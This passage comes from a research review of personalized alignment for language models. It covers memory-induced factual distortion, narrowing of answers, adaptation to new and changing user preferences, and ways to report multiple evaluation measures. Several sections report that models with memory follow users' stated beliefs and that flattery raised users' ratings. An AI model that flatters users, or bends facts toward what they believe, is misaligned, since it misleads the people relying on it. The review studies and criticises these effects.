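The notes added only 1 to 2 points to the chance rate on science and medicine, but 17 to 40 points on moral dilemmas. However, a note about someone's moral views may act as guidance on how that person wants the model to judge, so the moral results are weaker evidence of factual distortion than their size suggests. A useful control would be a question that explicitly asks for the general view.

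The notes had more effect than the conversation they came from, probably because they include the user's beliefs but not the assistant's objections. When the assistant in the conversation challenged the user instead of supporting them, the rate for moral dilemmas fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. When the user also admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%. Mem0 seems to store what users say about themselves but not what the assistant tells them.

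Stored beliefs can also improve answers. When the user had been right and the model wrong, the notes corrected 38–43% of the model's wrong answers on science and medicine and 72–87% of those on moral dilemmas. Because the model tends to follow the user's belief whether or not it is true, memory's effect on overall accuracy depends partly on how often users are right about what they ask.

Even preferences unrelated to the facts can cause errors. Okite and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and academic subjects, and added a preference, such as for concise answers or practical examples. The breakage rate, the share of previously correct answers that became wrong, was 5% for GPT-4.1 and 26% for Mistral-7B, an older and smaller model. Some of these changes would have happened by chance, but in other cases the preference disrupted the model's reasoning.

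Okite and colleagues address this problem by having the model answer the question first and then adapt the answer to the user. This reduced the share of questions on which the model gave a wrong answer or ignored the user's preference from 9.0% to 6.5% for Llama-3-70B and from 26.1% to 18.9% for Mixtral-8x7B.

*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that losses can be much larger. Its benchmark pairs 500 questions about users' own past with 500 factual questions on topics similar to those in the users' histories. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 8.8% of the factual questions correctly when the system added parts of the user's history to the prompt. But the prompt also told the model to answer from the relevant chat history, which did not contain the answers. The main results include no score for the same model without history, so they don't show how much the history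 reduced accuracy.

Sun and colleagues also trained a detector to recognize from the model's internal activity when personal information was likely to distort an answer. The system then removed the influence of that information. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on factual questions to 80.4%, while its accuracy on personal questions hardly changed (35.6% before, 34.8% after). However, the two kinds of question came from different datasets and are easy to tell apart, so the detector may have learned to separate trivia from questions about the user's life. A harder test would use questions that need both factual knowledge and personal information, such as whether a medicine is safe for someone with the user's allergies.

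### Longer-term effects on users

A paired test examines one answer at a time, but some effects of personalization may only build up over months. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that a few developers usually decide how a model behaves for people with very different values. Personalization could give those people more say, but it could also make users dependent on the model, narrow their views and polarize society.

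Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) have since measured narrowing in models' answers in *MemBubble*. They took 1,000 preferences from real conversations and wrote an open-ended question related to each. In their example, someone who has complained about immigration asks for local news, and the assistant keeps suggesting negative stories about foreigners. Six models answered each question ten times, and another model grouped equivalent answers.

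The main measure was entropy, which is 0 if all ten answers fall into one group and 1 if they split evenly between two. Across five memory systems, entropy was 34% lower on average than with no memory. For GPT-6 Sol, it fell from 1.46 to between 0.67 and 1.02. With memory, all ten answers fell into one group for about 34% of questions, compared with 6% without it.

Putting the user's entire history in the prompt did not reduce variety on average. The extracted memories had more effect than the conversations, as in Bensal and colleagues' experiment. This is probably because a memory system picks out the one preference related to the question, while the full history surrounds it with dozens of unrelated conversations.

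Tan and colleagues kept only questions that had produced varied answers without memory, so memory may reduce variety less for ordinary questions. Even if each user receives less varied answers, different users may receive different ones, so overall variety may not fall. The study measured what models write, so it can't show whether anyone's views became narrower.

Evidence on political views is also mostly about answers. Jain and colleagues had their 38 students rate how closely a model's explanations of US policies matched their own politics. Giving the model a student's conversations made no significant difference on average. But when the model guessed a student's views very accurately, ratings on a four-point scale were about 0.4 points higher for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 points higher for GPT-4.1 Mini than when it made no guess.

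If liberals and conservatives each receive explanations that suit them, their opinions may move further apart. To test this, researchers would have to measure people's opinions before and after they use a personalized or an ordinary assistant. An earlier experiment that Jain and colleagues cite comes closer to measuring effects on people. It found that they looked for information more selectively when they used language models for political explanations, which may or may not change what they believe.

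Sun and colleagues used small language models as students to study what people might learn from a personalized assistant. The students' accuracy was 10.5% lower on average after lessons from a personalized teacher than after lessons from an ordinary one. However, the ordinary teacher had to explain the answer in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, while the personalized one had to answer concisely from the chat history. That difference in teaching style alone could explain the result.

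Researchers have to study dependence in people over time. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI lists emotional over-reliance among the possible harms and says its research on the subject was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab have also run a randomized trial of chatbots' psychological and social effects, cited in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum. To isolate the effect of personalization, a trial would have to give some people an assistant with memory and others the same assistant without it, then compare how much each group relies on the assistant after several months.

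## Adapting to new users and to changing preferences

A personalized assistant keeps getting new users, and its existing users' preferences may change. Researchers use "adaptability" for three separate abilities: learning a new user's preferences from a few choices, staying accurate when users disagree more, and adjusting when a user's preferences change. A method can have one without the others. In Dong and colleagues' study, GPO performed best with new users but did no better than guessing on P-SOUPS, where users disagree most.

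### New users who supply 30 to 300 choices

Dong and colleagues tested new users only on Personal-LLM. The table shows accuracy when each new user supplied 30, 100 or 300 preference pairs.

| | 30 pairs | 100 pairs | 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pooled model, trained further on the new pairs | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Reward model of the most similar existing user | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
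| GPO | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Separate models trained on full data | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

With only 30 pairs, GPO recovered 9 of the 11 points between the pooled model and the separate models. But the study compared it with weak alternatives. Further training used only one pass through the new pairs, although the researchers had tried up to 100 passes on small datasets elsewhere. They left out Personalized RM because it has no built-in way to add a new user, but they could have kept the model fixed and fitted a new embedding to the 30 pairs. Personalized RM reached 0.88 for the users it had trained on, so the separate models' 0.85 is not the upper bound the study calls it.

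The meaning of GPO's result depends on how Dong and colleagues created the new users, which they don't state. They do mention that blending reward models can create new users, which is how Zollo and colleagues make all of theirs. If the new users are blends of the eight reward models that served as training users, the test is much easier than adapting to an unfamiliar person, because GPO has already learned from the choices of all eight and only has to work out the proportions. Also, when all eight reward models score response A above response B, every weighted average of them does too. No blended user could therefore disagree with the training users on the 13% of pairs where they all agree, though a real person could. The test would then show that GPO can interpolate between its training users.

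The new users could instead be the two of Personal-LLM's ten reward models that Dong and colleagues didn't train on, which would make the result more impressive. They are unlikely to be near copies of existing users. With 300 pairs, it's easy to tell which of the eight existing users agrees most with a new one, and if that user were a near copy, its reward model should have scored about 0.85 instead of 0.75.

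Zollo and colleagues' new-user experiment shows why such tests need a control, such as examples from a different user. When they gave a small language model up to five examples of responses that a simulated user liked, it wrote better responses for that user. But it also improved when they labelled the user's least favourite responses as favourites. This is probably because all the examples came from stronger language models, so they were worth imitating whatever the user's taste.

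### PAL's 36-point advantage

To adapt to a new user, PAL only has to learn how to weight the typical preferences it has already learned. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that, with ten choices from each new user in the Reddit TL;DR dataset, PAL reached 91.6% accuracy, compared with 55.3% for P-DPO, the previous best method.

However, these users' preferences are artificial. Chen and colleagues started from the relabelled data, in which each of ten workers always prefers either the longer or the shorter summary. They then overwrote the choices of 31 other workers in the same way, with a random 70% preferring longer summaries. Every new user is therefore one of two types that PAL has already been trained on, and a single choice is enough to tell which. A program that used one choice to identify the user's type, then simply compared lengths, would almost always be right. PAL's accuracy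 hardly changed between 10 and 100 choices (91.6% and 92.0%), as one would expect with so little to learn.

The comparison was also uneven, because P-DPO received none of the new users' choices. It used Li and colleagues' generic embedding for every new user and scored almost the same as the pooled model (55.4%). So the 36 points measure the difference between using ten choices and using none. Even a rule that always picked the longer summary would have scored about 70%. Rezk and colleagues' TL;DR data has the same numbers of existing and new users, so PAL's high ranking accuracy there may come from the same easy task.

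Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on the error for new users. Without constants and logarithms, it is

extra error ≤ √((D² + D × K²) / N) + √(K / m)

where N is the number of training users, m is the number of choices from the new user, K is the number of typical preferences, and D is the size of the numerical representation of a response. The last term is good news for newcomers, because the number of choices they must supply depends on K, which is small, and not on D, which is usually large. But "extra" means compared with the best possible model of this kind. If no mixture fits a person, the resulting error doesn't count. The proof also assumes that new users come from the same population as the training users. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL won't work for people who fall outside the mixtures it has learned.

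*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a more flexible approach, which learns a set of features from many people's choices and then fits a new user's weights using a few dozen pairs. If these weights can be negative, the model can represent someone who dislikes what everyone else likes. It still can't represent someone who cares about a feature that didn't affect anyone's choices in the training data, which is the problem Kang identified.

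### A few choices from real people

The older methods look worse on real preferences. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, tested several of them on filtered data from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. Their own method, P-GenRM, is a language model that reads three of a user's past choices, writes a description of the user and a scoring guide for the current question, and scores the responses. The table shows accuracy with 8-billion-parameter models.

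| | Chatbot Arena (%) | PRISM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | 57.3 | 56.7 |
| GPO | 57.9 | 57.3 |
| VPL | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| Pooled model | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| P-GenRM | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| P-GenRM, average of 24 scorings | 75.9 | 68.1 |

GPO, which did very well with Dong and colleagues' simulated newcomers, is 6 to 9 points below the pooled model here. Part of the gap may come from the training data, since the pooled model learned from the unfiltered version. Still, a method that adapts quickly to synthetic users may not help real ones.

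P-GenRM's accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. With fewer than three choices, the pooled model would have been better. The jump from two choices to three is suspiciously sharp, and each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the exact threshold may not hold elsewhere.

The average covers 24 scorings, 16 based on the user's own choices and eight on those of similar users. Adding the eight improved accuracy by 1 to 2 points. Using similar users' choices alone gave accuracies of 66.9% and 57.7%, below the pooled model on both datasets. This agrees with Dong and colleagues' finding that borrowing the most similar user's reward model hardly helps.

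Zhang and colleagues also claim that P-GenRM generalizes well to new users, based on a test on LaMP-QA, a dataset outside its training data. Six language models answered users' questions, and each reward model ranked the six using three of each user's past interactions. The score is the rank correlation between this ranking and one made by three stronger language models. P-GenRM averaged 0.638 over three subject areas, ahead of the much larger Qwen3-235B at 0.619. With only six models to rank, this is the smallest possible lead, equivalent to swapping two neighbouring models in one subject area. The ranking also adds up scores over all users, so a reward model could get it right without using any information about individuals.

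A gain with real users is better evidence. Shenfeld and colleagues report that people preferred GPT-4o's personalized answers to its default ones 67% of the time. But without a control like PRISM-X's pooled model, a comparison with default answers can't show how much of the gain came from personalization.

A stricter test would keep whole kinds of preference out of training. On P-SOUPS, for example, researchers could train on users who differ in length and difficulty, then test on users who differ in friendliness. On Personal-LLM, they could leave out user 8, who disagrees with most of the others. They should also report how many choices a new user has to make before a method beats the pooled model, because the user gets worse answers until then.

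### When sharing data starts to help

Dong and colleagues also varied the amount of training data for existing users. The counts seem to be totals across all users, because P-SOUPS has only about 53,000 pairs. If so, a count of 1,000 means about 170 pairs for each of its six users.

| | 1,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS: separate models | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
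| P-SOUPS: Personalized RM | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| P-SOUPS: VPL | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| P-SOUPS: GPO | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| P-SOUPS: conditional model | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Personal-LLM: separate models | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Personal-LLM: Personalized RM | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| TL;DR: separate models | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TL;DR: Personalized RM | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

On P-SOUPS, separate models are 19 points ahead of Personalized RM with 1,000 pairs but 4 points behind with 10,000. Testing only one of these sizes would have led to recommending the wrong method for the other. This reversal doesn't occur on the other two datasets, where Personalized RM is level or slightly ahead from the start.

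Sharing can hurt at first. Suppose, for example, that one user always prefers the longer response and another always prefers the shorter one. A separate model for each user has to learn one number, the score it adds for length. This number starts at 0, where the model gives each choice a probability of 0.5 and every recorded choice moves the number by 0.5 in the right direction.

A shared model computes the score for length as e × v, where e is the user's embedding and v is common to both users. Suppose e and v all start at 0.1. Each choice by the first user pushes v up by 0.5 × 0.1, and each choice by the second pushes it down by the same amount, so v doesn't change. The embeddings move apart, but each choice pushes that user's embedding by only 0.5 × 0.1, a tenth of the push in a separate model. Once the embeddings have reached, say, 1 and −1, every choice by either user pushes v in the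 same direction. The shared model then learns about length from both users' data, while a separate model still has only one user's.

Where users agree, their choices push v the same way from the beginning. This would explain why sharing costs nothing on Personal-LLM and TL;DR.

Slow learning is probably not the whole explanation, because Dong and colleagues tried up to 100 passes through the 1,000 pairs. With so few pairs, a shared model may also memorize them instead of learning what each user's choices have in common. Settings could matter too, because the researchers took most of those for Personalized RM, VPL and GPO from the original papers, which had used different data. VPL's drop from 0.57 to 0.54 with ten times as much data suggests that a single result can be off by several points. An error of that size could explain the 4-point gap, but not the 19-point one.

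Some personalized methods stay at chance level on P-SOUPS, no better than the pooled model. The conditional model receives the user's ID as a number in front of a long text and has to learn that this number can reverse which response is preferred. Until it learns this, users' opposing choices cancel out, so adding more of them doesn't help. Personalized RM receives the same information as a trainable embedding and reaches 0.86.

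GPO's failure is harder to explain. Dong and colleagues attribute it to the strong disagreement between users, which mostly restates the result. GPO may fail because it works from fixed numerical summaries of each response, made by Llama-2-7B. If these summaries don't separate friendly answers from unfriendly ones, more data won't help GPO learn the difference. Researchers could check this by training a simple classifier to recognize the six P-SOUPS styles from the same summaries.

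P-SOUPS also differs from the other datasets in its prompts, responses and kinds of preference, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of disagreement. A better experiment would vary only how much users disagree. Zollo and colleagues' method allows this, because one setting controls whether the simulated users resemble ten distinct reward models or all want much the same thing. Chen and colleagues did something similar with pictures, adding colour filters to some of the images and making one group of users prefer red and the other blue. PAL's advantage over a pooled model grew with the share of filtered pairs, reaching 95.2% against 75.4%.

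Evaluations should therefore report accuracy at several sample sizes and levels of disagreement, and include the pooled and separate models for comparison. They should also vary the number of users and the number of pairs per user independently. In Chen and colleagues' formula, more training users reduce one part of the error and more choices from the new user reduce the other. Dong and colleagues' 10,000 pairs came from a handful of users, and the crossover could be very different with 10,000 pairs from 500 people.

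### Preferences that change over months

All the results so far assume that each user's preferences stay the same. If they change, a model that weighs all past choices equally adapts slowly. Someone who has made 90 choices in favour of long answers and then switches to short ones must make another 90 before the new preference has equal weight. A developer could halve the weight of a choice for every 20 choices made since. The new preference would then catch up after about 20 choices, but the whole history would count for less than 30 recent choices, so random choices would have more influence. Zollo and colleagues suggest this balance between stability and flexibility as a subject for future work.

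*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models notice when a user's preferences change. One simulated user likes Socratic discussion but prefers direct advice after becoming a chief executive. The user mentions the new job but not the new preference. The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations. The model chooses among five responses to each question, and when a preference has changed, one of the wrong responses usually fits the old preference.

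The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly, and ten did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. Scores are low partly because the researchers kept only the roughly 9% of questions that five models had all answered wrongly without the history. A looser filter raised average accuracy by 12 points.

Models were wrong 2.7 percentage points more often, on average, when a preference had changed. When they were wrong, they chose the outdated response 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong responses. For Claude Opus 4.5, this means giving the outdated response to roughly 15% of questions about changed preferences instead of 12%. Every model showed this tendency, but it accounts for a small part of their errors. Most errors come from failing to identify the user's preference at all.

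A smaller test gives stronger evidence that models have trouble inferring a change. For 200 questions, the researchers gave the models only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0%, compared with 28.5% with the full history, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58.0%, compared with 63.5%, so finding the right conversation was not the main obstacle. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon.

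Memory tools didn't solve the problem. Searching the history for the ten messages most relevant to the question lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1% to between 40% and 42%. A conversation about a promotion shares few words with a question about leadership, so the search usually missed it. GPT-4.1 was about as accurate with the memory system Mem0 as with the full history.

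Other benchmarks make the change easier to see. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) adds, modifies and deletes preferences, and spreads the signs of each change over the simulated user's history. For example, the user might gradually lose interest in a type of food, or reject it outright. Li and colleagues also describe *STALE*, which checks whether a model recognizes that an old fact no longer holds, resists a question that assumes it does, and uses the new fact in its answer. A model could recognize that the old fact is outdated but still fail to use the new one.

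### Change, inconsistency and context

A person who chose long answers in May and short ones in August may have changed their mind, in which case an assistant should drop the old preference. But if the person has no firm preference, the assistant should give neither choice much weight, and if they want short answers only when they are busy, it should remember when each preference applies.

Repeated questions can separate change from inconsistency. Let w be the share of choices a person repeats when asked twice within a few days, and a the share they repeat after several months in the same situation. If a fraction c of their settled choices has reversed in the meantime, then

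a = (1 − c) × w + c × (1 − w), so c = (w − a) / (2w − 1)

If someone repeats 80% of their choices within days and 71% after months, c is 0.09 / 0.60, or 15%. Their later answers differ from the earlier ones 29% of the time, but real change accounts for only about half of those differences. Inconsistency may often account for more of them than real change does. People in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* failed to repeat about a third of their choices after three days, while most PRISM-X participants still agreed with what they had written two years before.

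HorizonBench avoids the problem of inconsistency by recording each simulated user's preferences as it generates the conversations. Every question therefore has a definite answer, but for the same reason the test can't show whether a model would mistake a random choice for a change in preference.

To make the changes realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named an experience they expected to have soon, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least 3 points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement is probably due to inconsistent rating. The published data includes experiences that people cancelled, and repeating the calculation on those would show how much. The participants were also unusual, since 87% worked in data annotation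 or AI training.

Even if all of the 17.5% is real, most of these experiences didn't cause a large change, but 59% of the questions in HorizonBench concern a changed preference. A model that readily treats preferences as changed could do well on the benchmark and annoy most real users. Evaluations should therefore always report accuracy on unchanged preferences alongside accuracy on changed ones.

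It can also be hard to tell a change in preference from a change in context. In one HorizonBench example, a restaurant owner asks for comfort after a breakup and enjoys answers in the form of stories. Months later, on the evening before a live radio debate, she asks for a boost of confidence. The benchmark treats a three-step plan as correct and another story as outdated. But many people would want stories after a breakup and a plan before a debate, even if both happened on the same day. A model could therefore choose the plan without detecting any change in her preferences, and choosing the story might reflect a poor reading of the situation.

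Zhang and colleagues treat such differences as part of a person's taste. Someone may want brief answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation. P-GenRM therefore writes a new description of the user for each question. With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, this approach correctly predicted 63.9% of choices on PRISM, compared with 58.5% for a method that writes one fixed description. On Chatbot Arena, the difference was only 1.4 points. The new descriptions may have helped on PRISM partly because the prompt could include participants' own statements about how an AI should respond.

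A test could distinguish a preference that depends on context from one that has changed by returning to the original situation. If the restaurant owner goes through another breakup and wants stories again, her preference depended on the situation. Researchers could also generate pairs of histories that contain the same event but differ in whether the preference changed afterwards, and include later choices that show whether it did. They could then count outdated answers and unnecessary updates. Tests should also allow clarifying questions. In HorizonBench, one sentence from the user added 11 to 22 points, but a model that has to pick one of five responses can't request that sentence.

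## Why one score misleads and how to report several together

Researchers usually compare personalized alignment methods by their mean ranking accuracy. The case against relying on that number, or on any other single score, has four premises:

1. An average favours users with common preferences.
2. A model can predict a user's choices without helping to write responses that suit the user.
3. A higher score can hide harm.
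4. The order of the methods changes with the data and with how much users disagree.

The results in *PAFO* show how an overall score can mislead. Of its 100 users on Personal-LLM, 85 belong to the majority, so they account for 85% of the overall score. VPL and GPO had similar overall scores, 81.3% and 80.6%, but VPL was right about minority users 50% of the time and GPO only 34%. The overall score can even fall when results for the minority improve. On DSP, reweighting the training data raised minority accuracy by 3 points and lowered majority accuracy by 2, so the overall score fell from 77.1% to 75.8%. A developer might accept or refuse that tradeoff, but couldn't see it from the overall score alone.

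The evidence on predictions and responses is less complete, since much of it comes from small models and paper titles. It is enough to justify testing the responses separately, but not to dismiss accuracy as worthless. Rezk and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a personalized reward model is responsible for checking whether it improves a language model's responses. Even *Personalized RewardBench*, which was designed to predict response quality, ranked six reward models in an order only weakly related to that quality.

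The evidence that gains hide harms is mixed. Flattery raised users' ratings in PRISM-X, but in Dong and colleagues' study the pooled model lost more safety than the separate models did, so personalization isn't always to blame. In a newer example, *LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 language models 12 weeks of synthetic app records about each user's food, clothing, housing and travel. GPT-5.1 scored the responses from 1 to 5 for personalization and for privacy, deducting privacy points when a response recited exact times and places or drew conclusions about the user's personality. Gemini Flash scored highest on personalization (3.90) but below 3 on privacy, while Kimi-K2.6 scored almost as high on personalization (3.83) and above 3 on privacy.

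The order of methods can change from one dataset to another. PReF had the lowest ranking accuracy of the personalized methods on Rezk and colleagues' TL;DR data and the highest on PRISM. PAL reached 87% on TL;DR, 71% on PRISM and only 49–51% on *Personalized RewardBench*, where guessing would score 50%. That benchmark has one question per user, so the researchers had to adapt PAL to it. Disagreement between users may explain some of these reversals, but the datasets also differ in size, subject and the number of choices per user.

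### The case for one number

A developer has to choose one system to release, and a single score gives them a way to choose when separate scores conflict. It also makes progress easy to follow. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts the results of many benchmarks on a single scale, so that people can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

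A more serious argument against using many measures is that they make selective reporting easier. If a new method is no better than the old one, and each of four unrelated measures has a 5% chance of wrongly showing an improvement, there is a 19% chance that at least one will. The researchers can then put that one in the abstract. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) describes this practice and warns that papers introducing a new method tend to favour that method in their comparisons.

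But reporting a single number also leaves room for selection, because someone has to choose which one to report. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) gives an example from drug discovery, where the winning method depended on whether readers saw the mean or the median. The choice also matters for Dong and colleagues' eight users. The separate models lead the pooled model by 9 points in mean accuracy, but the median is 0.80 for both.

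Choosing measures in advance helps prevent researchers from reporting only the results that favor their method. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises researchers to fix one primary measure before the experiment, add a few secondary ones, and report them all, whether or not they favor the new method. This limits selective reporting almost as well as using a single score, while still showing the other results.

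A developer can make a decision without a single score by using a rule that turns several results into a choice. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) describe such a rule at Spotify in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. They considered combining everything into one "overall evaluation criterion", but designing one takes long research and wide agreement within a company, and it usually leaves out some of the things that should not get worse.

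### Four methods on four measures

The next table combines Dong and colleagues' results on Personal-LLM. Safety is the score on RewardBench after training, which was 0.92 before.

| | Mean accuracy | Lowest user | Safety | New users, 30 pairs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Separate models | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 | not measured |
| Personalized RM | 0.84 | 0.57 | not measured | not measured |
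| GPO | 0.72 | 0.46 | not measured | 0.83 |

A quarter of the cells are empty, and half of those belong to Personalized RM, the method with the best mean. The separate models' score of 0.85 for new users doesn't belong in their empty cell, because those models were trained on the full data rather than on 30 pairs.

The filled cells in a row don't all describe the same trained model either. The separate models in the safety test had a different starting point and predicted users' choices with an accuracy of 0.77, not 0.81. A developer who reads across that row may see a combination of accuracy and safety that no single system achieved. Future studies should run every test on the same trained models.

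### Three rules for choosing

The least controversial rule is to reject any method that another method beats on every measure. In *LUNAR*, this rule leaves only four of the 19 models. It rejects nothing in the table above, because in every pair of methods, at least one is missing a score on some measure. On the two complete columns alone, Personalized RM and the separate models both beat GPO and the pooled model. But rejecting GPO on that basis would be a mistake for a service with many newcomers, because GPO has the best measured result for them.

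The rule also picks a winner less often as more measures are added. If two methods are equally good and their results on different measures are unrelated, the chance that one beats the other on every measure is 1 in 2 with two measures, 1 in 8 with four, and 1 in 512 with ten.

A second option is to set minimum standards and rank whatever passes. Zhang and colleagues divide their models at a score of 3 on both personalization and privacy, which is simply the middle of the scale. Six models score above 3 on both, and Kimi-K2.6 has the highest personalization score among them. The choice of minimum can change which method ranks first. In Dong and colleagues' results, only the separate models meet the earlier minimum of 0.70 for every user, but lowering it to 0.55 also admits Personalized RM, which then has the highest mean. A developer should therefore set the minimum before seeing the results,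 and should count an unmeasured cell as a failure until it is measured.

Spotify uses a similar rule. A change must improve at least one success measure and pass every guardrail. A guardrail is a measure that may not fall by more than a stated amount. For example, a feature meant to increase music listening must not take too much time away from podcasts. A change passes a guardrail only if the whole margin of error lies within the permitted loss. Suppose a developer accepts a loss of up to 2 points in safety. If the measured loss is 1 point and the margin of error is 3 points, the true loss could be 4 points, so the system doesn't pass yet.

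Schultzberg and colleagues show that success measures and guardrails need different statistical corrections. With several success measures, a useless change has several chances to look good, so each test must be stricter. Guardrails don't need this correction because a change must pass all of them, but a harmless change is then more likely to fail by chance, so more data is needed. For example, a change with an 80% chance of passing each of three unrelated guardrails has only a 51% chance of passing all three.

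The remaining rule is a weighted sum. Let w be the weight on mean accuracy and 1 − w the weight on the lowest user's accuracy. Before rounding, the separate models' mean is 0.8075, so Personalized RM wins if

0.84w + 0.57(1 − w) > 0.8075w + 0.71(1 − w)

This simplifies to 0.0325w > 0.14(1 − w), or w > 0.81. Personalized RM is the better choice only if the mean gets more than about 81% of the weight. With the means from the largest training size (0.88 and 0.86) and the same lowest scores, the threshold would be about 88%.

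Equal weights don't avoid the problem. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that carry out financial tasks, averages nine measures equally. Language models judge six of them, so their judgements make up 67% of the total. Someone who averaged mean accuracy with four fairness measures (the lowest score, the Gini coefficient, the coefficient of variation and the slope) would likewise give fairness 80% of the weight without having decided to. Measures with a wider range also affect the average more. The lowest-user column in the table spans 36 points and the two safety scores only 5, so differences in an equal average would mostly come from the lowest-user column.

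Sometimes the choice of weights hardly affects the ranking. *StoreBench* (2026) tests how well seven models run an online shop, and combines scores for business results, reliability and continuity. The top four models and the last one kept the same ranks under three different sets of weights. *FinTrace* checked its ranking of 13 models by leaving out one measure at a time, and five of the nine omissions left the ranking unchanged. In the comparison of Personalized RM with the separate models, however, leaving out the lowest user's score reverses the result. Anyone who publishes a weighted score should report the weights at which the winner changes.

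*Vote'n'Rank* (2022) raises the question of whether a high score on one criterion can compensate for a low score on another. A weighted sum assumes it can. This is reasonable for speed and cost, which affect the same person, but less so when the scores describe results for different people. Personalized RM's gain for user 7 does not help user 8. It is therefore better to start with minimum standards for fairness and safety, then use the primary measure to choose among the methods that pass.

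If several methods pass with similar scores, there may be no need to pick a winner. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) argues that a benchmark should mainly rule out clearly poor methods and help people choose among the rest.

### Letting the measures vote

Another way to avoid weights is to compare methods only by their rank on each measure, so that method A beats method B if it ranks higher on more measures. On mean accuracy, lowest-user accuracy and the rough slopes calculated earlier, the separate models beat every other method, followed by Personalized RM, GPO and the pooled model. But two of those three measures concern fairness, so the choice of measures now acts as the weights.

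Majority voting across measures can also produce a cycle. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked three language models by accuracy, speed and brevity on a formal logic test. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. By searching combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures, the researchers found such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects.

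Averaging the ranks prevents cycles but makes the order of two models depend on which other models are tested. In one history test, Claude 3 Opus ranked third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When the researchers added Llama-2, which came last overall, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude 3 Opus, although neither model's scores had changed. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so only Claude 3 Opus dropped a place in the speed ranking.

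Gordienko and colleagues prove that voting by an odd number of measures ranks models consistently under certain conditions. One is that the models can be placed on a line, such as from small to large, where each measure ranks models lower the further they are from a single best point. In their data, votes among three accuracy measures were always consistent, while votes among one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures were consistent 81% of the time. Personalized alignment resembles the second case, since accuracy, fairness and safety measure different things.

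Their procedure is still useful when no full ranking exists. They look for a method that beats every other one, and if there is none, they shortlist the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. Of 80 datasets from another collection, 40 gave a consistent ranking and 21 more had a single method that beat all others. In 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist left out at least one method. The developer then chooses from the shortlist by what matters most for the application.

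### Sampling error for each user

All of these rules depend on the scores being reliable, and scores for individual users often aren't. For an accuracy a measured on n test pairs, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

At 80% accuracy, the margin is about 8 points with 100 pairs and 20 points with 15. Those are roughly the numbers of choices each new user supplied in Rezk and colleagues' TL;DR and PRISM data. The true margins are wider because some of those choices were used to fit the model and were not available for testing.

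When each user has only a few test pairs, chance alone makes users look unequally served. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time for each of 100 users. The lowest user's measured accuracy will typically be about 53% with 15 test pairs per user and about 70% with 100. This measure could therefore suggest serious unfairness where there is none, and it tends to fall as researchers test more users.

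The usual margin is unreliable for small samples. In simulations, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that even with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian alternative, both of which take a few lines of code. If a model gets 12 of 15 pairs right, the usual interval runs from 60% to just over 100%, although accuracy cannot exceed 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 55% to 93%. If the model gets all 15 right, the usual margin is zero, but the Wilson interval runs from 80% to 100%.

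Measures of inequality need a different correction. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common measures of the gaps between groups, including the variance and the difference between the best and worst group, come out too high on average because they include random error. The same applies to individual users. For the variance, the correction is simple:

corrected variance = observed variance − average of aᵤ(1 − aᵤ) / nᵤ

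where aᵤ is user u's measured accuracy and nᵤ the number of test pairs. If the result is negative, it counts as zero.

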